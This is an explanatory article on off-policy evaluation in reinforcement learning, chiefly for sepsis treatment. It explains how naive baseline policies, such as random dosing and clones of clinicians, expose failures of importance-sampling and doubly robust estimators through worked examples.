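# Naive baselines as a check on off-policy evaluation

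## Judging a policy from records made under another

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates how well a decision rule would perform, using records made under a different rule. It is part of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, and is useful when a trial run would be dangerous or expensive. *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Thomas and Brunskill, 2016) mentions choosing an advertisement for a website visitor, a treatment for a patient and a curriculum for a student. Naive baselines are rules that need no learning from outcomes, such as acting at random or always doing the same thing. Researchers score them alongside a learned rule to check whether the scores can be trusted.

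### Sepsis care as a sequence of decisions

Most of the evidence on naive baselines comes from the treatment of sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Intensive-care doctors give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, drugs called vasopressors to raise it. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the traditional approach, which is to aim for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, give fluid until it stops helping, then start vasopressors if the shock persists. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and the right balance between the two treatments is still disputed. Doctors therefore treat similar patients differently, so old records might show which treatment works better.

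In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to learn a dosing rule from that variation. They took 17,083 intensive-care admissions from a Boston teaching hospital and divided each into 4-hour steps. At each step the patient is in a *state*, here one of 750 clusters of similar measurements. The doctor's *action* is one of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. The lowest level is no drug, and the other four are quartiles of the doses doctors had given. The *reward* is zero until the last step, when it is +100 if the patient survives and −100 if not. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory* is one patient's whole sequence of states, actions and rewards. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards, with each later step discounted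 by a factor γ slightly below one. The *value* of a policy is the average return it would produce.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) considers a closely related problem, and its figures illustrate the scale of the returns. In its cohort, 21% of patients died and the average stay was 13 steps. With the paper's γ of 0.95, a reward of 100 at the end of an average stay is worth about 0.95¹³ × 100, or 51, at the start. The doctors' average return is therefore roughly 0.51 × (79 − 21), or 30. This average over the actual data is the *recorded return*.

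Raghu and colleagues, a group that included Komorowski and Celi, had already used the 25-dose grid in 2017, with a reward at the end of the stay, according to the review *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*. The AI Clinician made the problem famous in 2018, and other groups took up the design. For instance, *Machine learning-guided early treatment of sepsis* (Brant, Kennedy and colleagues, 2021) applied 4-hour steps and a five-by-five grid to records from 14 Pennsylvania hospitals.

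The main result of the 2018 paper was an OPE estimate. Using 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals, Komorowski and colleagues estimated the median value of the doctors' policy at 56.9 and that of the learned policy at 84.5. Nobody had treated a patient by the learned policy, and nobody could responsibly have done so without prior evidence that it was safe. The estimate was supposed to be part of that evidence. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied to critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), stressing that the evaluation was purely retrospective and that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

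### Importance sampling

The *behaviour policy* $\pi_b$ is the one that produced the records, here the doctors' habits. The *target policy* $\pi_e$ is the one whose value the analyst wants. Take a trajectory $\tau$ with states $s_t$, actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$ over $H$ steps. Its probability under any policy $\pi$ is

$$p_\pi(\tau)=p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\;p(r_t,s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

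Only the factors $\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$ depend on the policy. The rest describe who arrives in intensive care and how bodies respond to drugs, and they stay the same whoever picks the doses. Divide the trajectory's probability under the target policy by its probability under the behaviour policy, and the unknown medical factors cancel:

$$w(\tau)=\frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

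This product is the *importance weight*. If the target policy would have produced a patient's doses twice as often as the doctors did, that patient counts double. Write $G(\tau)$ for the return. The average of weight times return over the doctors' patients is then

$$\sum_\tau p_{\pi_b}(\tau)\,\frac{p_{\pi_e}(\tau)}{p_{\pi_b}(\tau)}\,G(\tau)=\sum_\tau p_{\pi_e}(\tau)\,G(\tau),$$

which is the value of the target policy. The plain importance sampling estimate replaces the theoretical average with the one over the $n$ trajectories in hand:

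$$\hat V_{\text{IS}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_iG_i.$$

It is unbiased, meaning that its average over many imaginary sets of records equals the true value.

That may be little comfort with a single set of records. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, writes out every weight for twelve short records of an engine that an operator can either keep or replace. The behaviour policy picks each option with probability one half in each of four periods, and the target policy is deterministic. Each period in which the recorded action matches the target policy's choice multiplies the record's weight by 1/0.5 = 2, and each mismatch multiplies it by zero. Only one of the twelve records matches in all four periods. It has weight 16 and return 2.224, so the estimate is 16 × 2.224 / 12, or 2.97, compared with a true value of 2.05.

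### What the argument assumes

The cancellation is exact, but it holds only under three assumptions.

*Overlap* is the degree to which the records contain the actions that the target policy would take. At minimum, Thomas and Brunskill require that any action with zero probability under the behaviour policy in a given state also have zero probability under the target policy. Otherwise some trajectories that the target policy could produce can never appear in the records, and the sum leaves them out. A tiny probability in the denominator is nearly as troublesome as zero. Komorowski and colleagues restricted their learned policy to treatments that doctors gave fairly often, and in 513 of the 750 states its recommended action was one that doctors had chosen more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states the figure was 5% or less, so a single match between the doctor's action and the policy's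 multiplies the weight by about 20 or more. The team conceded in their 2019 reply that "little inference can be drawn" where the two policies differ.

The analyst must also know the behaviour probabilities. A computer that picks advertisements at random can log the probability of each pick. Doctors don't log theirs, so analysts estimate the probabilities from the same records, for example as the share of patients in each cluster who received each dose. Small errors compound because the weight is a product over all the steps. If the estimate is 10% too low at every one of 13 steps, the weight is nearly four times too large.

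Finally, the records must contain every common cause of treatment and outcome. Suppose a doctor notices something alarming that never reaches the database, and gives a higher dose because of it. Patients on high doses will then do worse than others in the same recorded state for reasons unrelated to the dose. The medical factors in the derivation then differ between the two policies and don't cancel. Rawat illustrates this with a variant of the engine problem in which engines come in two equally common grades that the records omit. One grade wears out with probability 0.3 per period and the other with probability 0.7, but operators keep engines of the worse grade 75% of the time and those of the better grade only 25%. The wear rate among the engines they keep is therefore 0.6, but it would be 0.5 under a policy that kept every engine. An analyst who uses the recorded rate estimates the target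 policy's value at 4.74, when the true value is 5.34, and collecting more records would not reduce this error.

No statistical test on the records can establish this last assumption. Gottesman and colleagues say that the case for it has to come from clinical knowledge, and that measuring a cause is not enough if the state summary then discards it. The summary also affects the policy a good deal. When they sorted patients into 100 clusters and repeated the sorting from different random starts, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only 26% of treatment choices.

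### Weighted importance sampling and effective sample size

Plain importance sampling can produce absurd numbers. On the sepsis data Gottesman and colleagues obtained estimates many orders of magnitude outside the range from −100 to +100 in which any true value must lie. Weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories:

$$\hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iG_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

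Weighted importance sampling (WIS) produces a weighted average of the recorded returns, so its estimate always lies within their range. On the twelve engine records, the estimate is 2.22, the return of the only record with nonzero weight. The AI Clinician's 84.5 came from WIS. The team estimated the doctors' 56.9 directly from the recorded treatments and outcomes, without reweighting, because the doctors' own policy had produced the records.

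Thomas and Brunskill explain that WIS is biased towards the value of the behaviour policy when the sample is small. With a single trajectory, the weight appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the estimate is that patient's return, whatever the target policy. As trajectories accumulate, the estimate moves towards the target policy's value, and it is consistent, meaning that its error vanishes with unlimited data. Gottesman and colleagues warn that when the unweighted estimate varies widely, the more stable WIS estimate computed from the same weights is suspect too.

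How many trajectories an estimate really rests on is the subject of the *effective sample size* (ESS),

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

The effective sample size (ESS) ranges from $n$, when all trajectories have equal weight, down to 1, when one trajectory holds all the weight, as in the twelve engine records. Long trajectories tend to bring it closer to 1. Gottesman and colleagues use the term differently, for the number of patients with a non-zero weight, which is never smaller than the ESS as defined here and can be much larger.

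### Other estimators

*Per-decision weighting* multiplies each reward by only the ratios up to that step, because a later action cannot affect an earlier reward. This usually reduces the variance. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write it as $\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}w_{1:t}\,r_t$ for each trajectory, where $w_{1:t}$ is the product of the first $t$ ratios. It needs the same three assumptions as plain importance sampling. It does not reduce the variance in the sepsis problem, because the only reward arrives at the last step and there are no later ratios to drop. It is also just as vulnerable to wrong behaviour probabilities. In a 16-step simulation by Rawat, using wrong probabilities moved its average error from about −0.06 to +79, in a problem where no policy can average a return above 16.

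*Fitted Q evaluation* (FQE) uses no importance weights, so it doesn't need the behaviour probabilities. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, introduced it as a series of ordinary regressions. It learns a function $Q(s,a)$, the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the target policy from then on. The analyst starts with an arbitrary guess at $Q$. For each recorded step, the analyst adds the observed reward to the discounted value that the current guess assigns to the next state under the target policy's action. The analyst then fits a new $Q$ to all these sums and repeats the process. The estimate is the average of the final $Q$ over patients' starting states, with the target policy's actions. FQE needs a type of function flexible enough to describe the true $Q$, and records that contain the target policy's actions, since the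 regression extrapolates where they are missing. Unrecorded causes of both the actions and the outcomes can still bias the estimate. Jiang and Li consider the bias of regression-based estimates in general hard to quantify from the data, which in their view makes the estimates less credible than their low variance suggests.

A *doubly robust* (DR) estimate combines the two approaches. It starts from a model's prediction and corrects it with importance-weighted errors. Jiang and Li compute it backwards from the end of each trajectory:

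$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+\frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big(r_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big),\qquad D_{H+1}=0.$$

Here $\hat Q$ is the model's estimate of $Q$, perhaps from FQE, and $\hat V(s_t)$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the target policy's actions. The DR estimate is the average of $D_1$ over trajectories. If the behaviour probabilities are correct and the analyst fitted the model on separate data, the estimate is unbiased even if the model is poor. If the probabilities are wrong but the model is correct, the bias is still small, but the estimate can be less precise. In Rawat's simulation, this case left the average error near zero but raised the typical error from 0.76 to 6.4. With both wrong, the average error was 1.7 and the typical error was 7.9.

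### How anyone would notice a failure

An analyst who estimates the value of an untried treatment policy cannot check the estimate against outcomes, because no group of patients has been treated under that policy. A confidence interval is of limited help because it describes only the scatter of the estimate. If the estimate is biased, the interval can be centered on the wrong value, a possibility that Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge for their own intervals.

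Evaluators also can't solve the problem by choosing the best estimator in advance, because no single estimator is best in all conditions. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 methods in eight simulated environments, where they could run each target policy 10,000 times and measure its value directly. No method consistently performed best. The most reliable, a hybrid of FQE and doubly robust weighting, came within 10% of the best performer in 30% of conditions, while the leading pure importance-weighting method did so in under 5%. Evaluators working from a hospital database can't measure a policy's value directly, so they can't use that measurement to tell which condition they are in.

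Occasionally an estimate is wrong in a way that is clear from its value alone. In one estimate, Gottesman and colleagues used a fitted model of the disease and got a value of about 70 for their learned policy. On their scale, 50 means that no patient dies, so 70 would require every patient to survive and stays to be much shorter as well. This check would not have caught an equally unfounded estimate of 45.

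Analysts can check an off-policy estimate by running policies whose rough rank they already know through the same estimator, on the same records, as the learned policy. Hardly anyone believes that random doses, or no treatment for anybody, would save more septic patients than intensive-care doctors do, and a policy that faithfully copies the doctors' choices should score about what the doctors scored. If random dosing scores higher than the doctors, a fault in the estimator or the data is far more likely than random dosing being better. The learned policy's high score is then also in doubt, because it came from the same procedure.

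## The naive policies, and what a copy of the record should score

Before an estimator can score a naive policy, the analyst has to write the policy as a probability for every action in every state. Policies that don't depend on the patient's state can each be written in one line. Let $K$ be the number of actions, 25 in the sepsis problem, and let $\varepsilon$ be a small number such as 0.01. *Position* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2024), a critique of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions, sets out all of these policies except the one-action rule, in slightly different notation.

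| Policy | Probabilities, the same in every state |
|---|---|
| Random | $1/K$ for each action |
| Zero treatment | $1-\varepsilon$ for no drug, $\varepsilon/(K-1)$ for each other action |
| Maximum treatment | $1-\varepsilon$ for the top level of both drugs, $\varepsilon/(K-1)$ for each other action |
| Alternating | $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ for no drug, $(1-\varepsilon)/2$ for the top level of both, $\varepsilon/(K-2)$ for each other action |
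| One action for everyone | $1-\varepsilon$ for the commonest action in the data, $\varepsilon/(K-1)$ for each other action |
| Action-frequency | $p_a$, the share of all recorded steps at which doctors took action $a$ |

### What each rule probes

The random policy gives every dose a probability of 0.04, so the ratio at each step is $0.04/\pi_b(a\mid s)$. The numerator is constant, so patients' weights differ only because of the behaviour probabilities and the length of stay. A dose with a behaviour probability of 80% multiplies the weight by 0.05, and one with a probability of 1% multiplies it by 4. Evaluating the random policy therefore mainly tests the behaviour model's small probabilities.

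The zero-treatment policy puts nearly all the weight on patients who never received either drug, most of whom were less ill to begin with. If it scores well, the recorded state probably misses part of how ill patients were. The maximum-treatment policy puts the weight on patients who received top doses throughout, who are usually the sickest. It should score badly, but a low score is weak evidence that the estimator works, because confounding by severity alone could also produce one.

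Despite its name, the alternating policy has no memory. At each step it chooses with equal probability between no drug and the maximum dose of both. Hardly any doctor treats a patient that way, so the policy shows what an estimator returns when there is almost no overlap with the recorded treatments.

The action-frequency policy keeps the overall mix of treatments but doesn't match them to patients. If the estimator works, the gap between the policy's score and the recorded return measures how much that matching was worth. Suppose doctors give no drug at 40% of all steps. Among patients left untreated, one who was 80% likely to be untreated has a ratio of 0.4/0.8, or 0.5, and one who was only 10% likely has a ratio of 0.4/0.1, or 4, so patients whose doctors did something unusual for their condition count most.

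The one-action rule is the same as zero treatment wherever giving no drug is the most common choice, but in other problems it can be a reasonable default. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, scored it on a choice among 18 combinations of ventilator settings, using a weighted per-decision estimator. In a database of 21,595 stays at many American hospitals, they estimated mortality at 17.5% for the most common setting, 15.2% for random settings and 14.3% for the physicians. In a second database of 5,105 stays, the estimates were 32.0%, 32.3% and 30.6%, in the same order. Both naive rules scored worse on mortality than the physicians in both databases, as they should.

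The results differed for the secondary outcomes in the larger database, where both rules beat the physicians on blood oxygen and blood pressure. Patients spent an estimated 49.9% of the time in the target range for blood oxygen under random settings and 53.2% under the one-action rule, compared with 47.8% under the physicians. The estimator may be wrong, or the physicians may not have been aiming for the study's target ranges. For mortality, the random policy was the worst only in the smaller database, although Liu and colleagues wrote that it had the worst outcome of all.

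### Small probabilities in place of zeros

Without $\varepsilon$, a constant policy would give zero weight to every patient whose doctor departed from it even once. If every patient gets zero weight, weighted importance sampling (WIS) divides zero by zero. Analysts avoid this by *softening* the policy, moving a little probability to the other actions. Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula used in the table above and describe $\varepsilon=0.01$ as a typical rule of thumb. The estimate is then for the softened policy, which they consider usually close enough to the original.

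Other groups soften differently. In their sepsis experiment, Matsson, Litman and Johansson (2025), in *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, gave each action a 1% probability. With 25 actions, that leaves 76% for the chosen one. Their typical record has six steps, and over six steps such a policy departs from its own rule at least once in 81% of cases. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, move 10% of the probability towards the behaviour model instead:

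$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=0.9\cdot\mathbf 1\{a=a^*\}+0.1\,\hat\pi_b(a\mid s),$$

where $a^*$ is the action that the policy recommends. A mismatch then always multiplies the weight by exactly 0.1, however rare the recorded dose was.

Equal softening doesn't have this property. If the behaviour model gave the recorded dose a probability of 0.0001 and the softened policy gives it 0.01, the mismatch multiplies the patient's weight by 100. The patient gains influence on the score because of a dose the original policy would never have given.

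A made-up cohort of 20 patients shows how far the choice can move a score. The doctors give no drug with probability 0.8 at each of six steps. Sixteen patients receive nothing throughout and survive, for a return of +100. Four receive nothing for five steps and then a dose with a behaviour probability of 0.02, and die, for a return of −100. The recorded return is 60. The WIS score of zero treatment depends on the softening:

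| Softening | Weight of a patient who died, relative to a survivor | WIS score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 |
| 1% shared among the other 24 actions | 0.017 | 99 |
| 10% towards the behaviour model | 0.082 | 96 |
| 1% for each action | 0.53 | 77 |

Every row uses the same patients and estimator. A paper that reports a score for a constant policy should therefore also report how the policy was softened. The random policy needs no softening, and neither does the action-frequency policy if every action occurs in the training data.

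### Four things called copying

A policy that copies the doctors is the most informative baseline, because its correct score is roughly known in advance. But researchers use four different versions of it, and only some should reproduce the recorded return.

The simplest copy is the list of recorded actions. Its score is the average return in the data, which requires no estimator. Liu and colleagues call this the physicians' policy. If an analyst instead encodes the list as a policy that gives probability one to whatever the doctor did, each patient's weight becomes the product of $1/\pi_b$ over all steps. Over 13 steps, the weight is 8,192 if each dose had a behaviour probability of 0.5, and about 67 million if each had a probability of 0.25. The score is then mostly the return of the patient whose treatment was least probable under $\pi_b$.

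The *fitted behaviour model* $\hat\pi_b$ is the model that supplies the denominators of the weights. If the analyst also uses it as the target policy, every ratio is a number divided by itself:

$$w_i=\prod_{t}\frac{\hat\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}{\hat\pi_b(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})}=1,\qquad \hat V_{\text{WIS}}=\frac{\sum_i 1\cdot G_i}{n}=\frac1n\sum_iG_i,\qquad \text{ESS}=\frac{n^2}{n}=n.$$

The score is the recorded return, and the effective sample size (ESS) equals the full sample size. The derivation does not require $\hat\pi_b$ to be a good model. The ratios would still be one if an analyst replaced it with random dosing or a model of doctors in another country, as long as every recorded action had a non-zero probability.

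The result is still worth checking because coding errors can break it. The numerator and denominator may number the actions or standardise the patient's measurements differently, or the code may apply a minimum probability to only one of them. Softening can also break the identity. Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications*, softened both the clinicians' policy and the learned one to make the comparison fair. If the softened clinicians' policy appears only in the numerator, the clinicians' ratios are no longer one and their score becomes an estimate with its own error.

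For the doubly robust (DR) estimate the identity is only approximate. With unit ratios, the recursion from the previous section adds up to

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}=\frac1n\sum_iG_i+\frac1n\sum_i\sum_t\gamma^{t-1}\Big[\hat V(s_{i,t})-\hat Q(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\Big].$$

Since $\hat V$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the behaviour model's actions, the second term is close to zero if the recorded actions look like draws from that model. A large gap would suggest that the model is wrong in a way that matters for $\hat Q$. Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) uses no weights, so the identity doesn't apply to it, and its score for the copy is a real prediction that the analyst can compare with the recorded return.

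A *cloned policy* is a different model trained on the same task of predicting the doctor's action. Its ratios should be near one, and its score should be near the recorded return. The fourth kind of copy always takes the action that clinicians take most often in each state. It resembles the doctors closely at any single step, but it is a different policy and may have a different value.

### The same network, trained twice

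In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) scored both a behaviour model and a separate clone. They used data from the Boston hospital whose records were used to train the AI Clinician, with the same grid of 25 doses and 4-hour steps, and held out 500 patients for evaluation. The return is +1 for survival and −1 for death, discounted by 0.99 per step, so every true value lies between −1 and 1. Their main estimator is a weighted form of DR that limits each step's ratio to between 1/20 and 20, and they also report the FQE estimate.

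Their own policy starts with a language model trained to predict the clinicians' doses. The model proposes eight doses. A separate network discards any on which its two value estimates disagree too much, then picks the remaining dose with the highest estimated value. They compared this policy with random dosing, the language model before any training on the records, and a neural-network method related to the AI Clinician.

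| Policy | DR | FQE | ESS (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted behaviour model | +0.667 | +0.567 | 500 |
| Separately trained clone | −0.481 | +0.583 | 2.46 |
| Random | −1.498 | +0.395 | 1.0 |
| Untrained language model | +0.181 | +0.308 | 2.1 |
| Relative of the AI Clinician | −0.517 | +0.646 | 1.0 |
| Pei and colleagues' policy | +0.881 | +0.685 | 1.9 |

As the derivation predicts, the behaviour model has an ESS of 500, which Pei and colleagues call "an implementation identity" and not a validation of the model. Its DR score is also about right. Of the 500 patients, 15.2% died, and the average stay was 9.6 steps. If patients who died stayed about as long as those who survived, the recorded return is roughly 0.70 × 0.99^8.6, or 0.64. By that estimate, the FQE score of 0.567 is about 0.07 too low.

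Pei and colleagues trained the clone on the same patients as the behaviour model and with the same architecture, two hidden layers of 256 units, but started from different random weights. The two models' scores differ by only 0.016 under FQE but by 1.148 under DR. Taken literally, the clone's score of −0.481 would mean that about three quarters of patients would die if treated by a close imitation of their doctors. The language model trained on the clinicians' doses, before any selection by value, also had a negative score, −0.108, and a larger version scored −0.425.

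Different starting weights are probably not the only source of the gap. Pei and colleagues also ran the clone at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability toward the likelier doses. This changes the treatment policy, though an analyst might not think of a temperature setting that way. Doses with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.57, 0.28 and 0.15. If the behaviour model kept the original probabilities, a patient who received the most common of the three doses at every step of an average stay would have about 43 times the weight of a patient who always received the least common.

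The random policy's score of −1.498 is outside the possible range, which can happen with DR but not with WIS. A single patient had 98.8% of the weight. Random dosing scored below the doctors, so an analyst who looked only at the ranking would count the check as passed. But the out-of-range score shows that the estimate behind the ranking had failed.

This matters for the paper's main result, a DR advantage of 0.214 over the clinicians, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The same estimator missed the expected score of the clone, an imitation policy, by more than five times that advantage. For the paper's policy, one patient carried two thirds of the weight and the ESS was even lower than for the clone. The clone's interval, from −0.819 to +0.896, was wide enough to include the clinicians' score. The interval for the paper's policy was about an eighth as wide despite the lower ESS, so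 its narrowness is not evidence of precision.

The FQE results are better evidence for the policy. FQE ranked random dosing below the clinicians and scored the clone almost the same as the behaviour model. It put the authors' policy 0.118 above the clinicians, which is more than its error of about 0.07 on the behaviour model, though not by much. But it also put the relative of the AI Clinician above the clinicians. Either both learned policies are better than doctors, or FQE overestimates policies that choose doses for their high estimated value. The clone's score doesn't show which explanation is right, because the clone never departs far from what doctors do. The agreement between DR and FQE is weaker evidence than it may seem, since DR uses the same FQE predictions, as Pei and colleagues acknowledge.

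### How small differences compound

Pei and colleagues attribute the clone's low ESS to small differences at each step that compound over the stay. The 500 patients had 4,787 steps in total, an average of 9.6 each. If the clone gives one patient's recorded doses 20% more probability than the behaviour model at every step, that patient's weight is 1.2^9.6, or 5.8. If it gives another patient's doses 20% less, the weight is 0.8^9.6, or 0.12. The first patient then counts 49 times as much as the second, and if both stays were twice as long, the ratio would be about 2,400.

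A rough model shows how large the differences must be to bring the ESS down to 2 or 3. Suppose the logarithm of the total weight follows a bell curve with variance $s^2$. The ESS is then about $n\,e^{-s^2}$. If the logarithm of a single step's ratio has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the steps vary independently, then $s^2=\sigma^2T$ over $T$ steps. If a patient's ratios all err in the same direction by the same amount, $s^2=\sigma^2T^2$. With 500 patients and 9.6 steps each, this gives the following figures, where the typical ratio is $e^\sigma$:

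| Typical ratio at one step | ESS, independent steps | ESS, same direction throughout |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 458 | 216 |
| 1.25 | 310 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 1 |

Independent errors of 10% or 25% are fairly harmless. The ESS would fall to about 5 only if the two networks disagreed by a factor of two at a typical step. Errors that persist through a stay are much more damaging, and a typical difference of 25% is then enough to lower the ESS to about 5. Persistent errors are also more plausible. A patient's condition at noon resembles their condition at four o'clock, so a network that underrates a dose at noon will probably underrate it again.

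A few large disagreements may also have contributed. Only 0.19% of the clone's ratios, or about nine steps in the whole test set, reached the limits of 1/20 and 20. But a single ratio of 20 multiplies a patient's weight twentyfold, so the share of ratios that hit the limit is a poor guide to whether the weights are usable.

The choice of behaviour model affects the ESS in the same way, since it changes every denominator. Sun and Tang tried a neural network as the behaviour model, but it gave a low ESS. They reported only evaluations with a nearest-neighbour model, which estimates the probability of a dose from the doses given to the most similar patients.

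### Mixing every policy with the record

At a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues prevented the weights from collapsing. They had 571 patients there, of whom 34% died, and they reduced the 25 actions to five levels of vasopressor. They replaced each policy $q$ with a mixture,

$$\pi(a\mid s)=(1-\lambda)\,\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)+\lambda\,q(a\mid s),$$

and lowered $\lambda$ until the weights of their language-model policies were well spread. At every time point, the ESS had to be at least 10% of the validation patients, and no patient could hold more than 10% of the weight. They then applied the same limit on $\lambda$ to the other policies, including random dosing. This is the same operation as Sun and Tang's softening, except that the spread of the weights determines how much of the original policy remains.

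The scores became stable and nearly indistinguishable. The clinicians, random dosing and the clone from the first hospital all scored +0.330. The difference between random dosing and the clinicians was 0.000, with an interval from −0.063 to +0.060. Pei and colleagues' policy scored +0.387, but the interval for its advantage over the clinicians included zero.

The tie doesn't show that random doses of vasopressor are as good as a doctor's, because the policy being scored is a mixture of random doses and the behaviour model. Suppose $\lambda$ were 0.1. The "random" policy would then follow the behaviour model nine times in ten. For a dose that the doctors gave with probability 0.9, the mixture's probability would be 0.83, and the ratio would be 0.92. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, every mixed policy approaches the behaviour model, and its importance-weighted score approaches the clinicians'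 own. Mixing makes the estimate more reliable by replacing the original policy with one closer to current practice. But a random baseline then no longer tests much, because the analyst has removed most of what made it a bad policy.

### Doing what clinicians most often do

Matsson and colleagues proposed the most-common-action rule as a treatment policy in its own right. They fitted decision trees to the clinicians' choices, so that each branch of a tree groups similar patients, and let the policy pick the commonest treatment in the patient's group. In a more flexible version, the policy chooses among the $k$ commonest treatments in proportion to how often clinicians chose them:

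$$\pi_k(a\mid s)=\frac{\hat\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'\in\text{top }k}\hat\pi_b(a'\mid s)}\quad\text{if } a \text{ is among the top } k,\text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

With $k=1$ this policy is the deterministic rule, and with $k=K$ it is the behaviour model. The deterministic rule uses no outcomes, so it counts as naive, but its weights are far from one because a single mismatch removes a patient from the estimate. If the most common dose had a probability of 0.55 at each of six steps, only 2.8% of patients would match the rule at every step.

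They tested it on two diseases, repeating the procedure on 50 random splits of the data and averaging the WIS estimates. The first test used 1,565 patients with rheumatoid arthritis, a chronic inflammation of the joints, and eight treatment options. The reward is 10 minus a disease-activity score, so higher is better. The clinicians scored −1.1 and the most-common-action rule scored 0.7. The rule's ESS was 406, compared with 779 for the behaviour policy. The middle halves of the two sets of estimates didn't overlap. In the second test, on the first 24 hours of sepsis treatment, the rule scored 74.1 and the clinicians 71.6, on a scale from −100 to 100. The rule's ESS was only 64 out of 2,297, and the estimates overlapped. Allowing the three most common doses raised the ESS to 629 and gave a score of 75.1.

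A rule that imitates clinicians without learning from outcomes can receive a higher estimate than the clinicians themselves. In the arthritis data, the estimate is based on hundreds of patients, so a collapse of the weights doesn't explain this. Matsson and colleagues suggest that the rule acts like a majority of clinicians and so removes unwarranted variation between them. If most doctors choose well and a few choose badly, the majority choice will be better than the average doctor's.

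A less flattering explanation is that the patients who match the rule throughout may have been doing well anyway. Patients whose drug works tend to stay on it, and staying on the same drug is usually the most common choice. The trees account for recorded disease activity, but they can't adjust for anything the clinician noticed that isn't in the registry. Matsson and colleagues acknowledge that there may be such unrecorded causes.

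Matsson and colleagues' random policy shows why the ESS has to be read next to the score. In sepsis it scored 97.9, the highest of all the policies compared, including four that used reinforcement learning, but its ESS was 1.6. In arthritis it scored 1.7, ahead of the most-common-action rule and every reinforcement-learning policy, with an ESS of 1.3. In the arthritis experiment, they made the random policy deterministic, so it drew one treatment and gave it probability one, unlike the uniform policy in the table at the start of this section.

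## How a few records can decide the score

Multiplying probabilities over several steps can produce a score like the 97.9 that Matsson and colleagues obtained for random dosing, even with no coding error and no hidden difference between patients. A case small enough to work by hand shows this.

### Ten patients, three decisions

Ten patients each face three decisions between a usual action and a rare one. Clinicians choose the usual action with probability 0.9, whatever the patient's condition, and the analyst knows this. The random policy chooses each action with probability 0.5. Each usual action therefore multiplies a patient's weight by 0.5/0.9, or about 0.556, and each rare action by 0.5/0.1, or 5.

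| Actions received | Patients | Weight of each | Each patient's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three usual | 7 | 0.171 | 0.9% |
| Two usual, one rare | 2 | 1.543 | 8.5% |
| One usual, two rare | 1 | 13.889 | 76.4% |

This sample is not unusual. On average, ten patients treated by these clinicians would include 7.3, 2.4 and 0.3 of the three kinds. Yet the effective sample size (ESS) is only 1.67.

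Suppose the return is +1 for survival and −1 for death, and eight of the ten patients survive. The clinicians score 0.60. The random policy's score under weighted importance sampling (WIS) depends on which two patients died. If both were among the seven with the smallest weights, it scores 0.96. If one was the heavily weighted patient and the other was among the seven, it scores −0.55.

There are 45 ways to choose the two patients who died. The random policy beats the clinicians in the 36 where the heavily weighted patient survives, and loses in the other nine. If treatment has no effect on who dies, the random policy therefore wins 80% of the time. Its average score over the 45 cases is still exactly 0.60, the same as the clinicians', because its losses are larger than its wins. The estimator is therefore not biased in its favour here.

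### When one patient has nearly all the weight

If one patient has nearly all the weight, the WIS estimate is essentially that patient's outcome. When survival counts as +1 and death as −1, an 85% survival rate gives the clinicians an average return of 0.70, while the policy scores about +1 or −1. If the weights are unrelated to the outcomes, a useless policy therefore scores higher than the clinicians 85% of the time. This happens more often when the clinicians' survival rate is higher, because the heavily weighted patient is then more likely to have survived.

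Sharing the weight equally between two patients reduces the figure to 72%, since both must survive. It falls to 61% with three patients and 52% with four, then fluctuates around 50%. Most of the policies that Pei and colleagues tested on their 500 patients had an ESS between 1 and 2.5, well within the range where a useless policy wins more than half the time.

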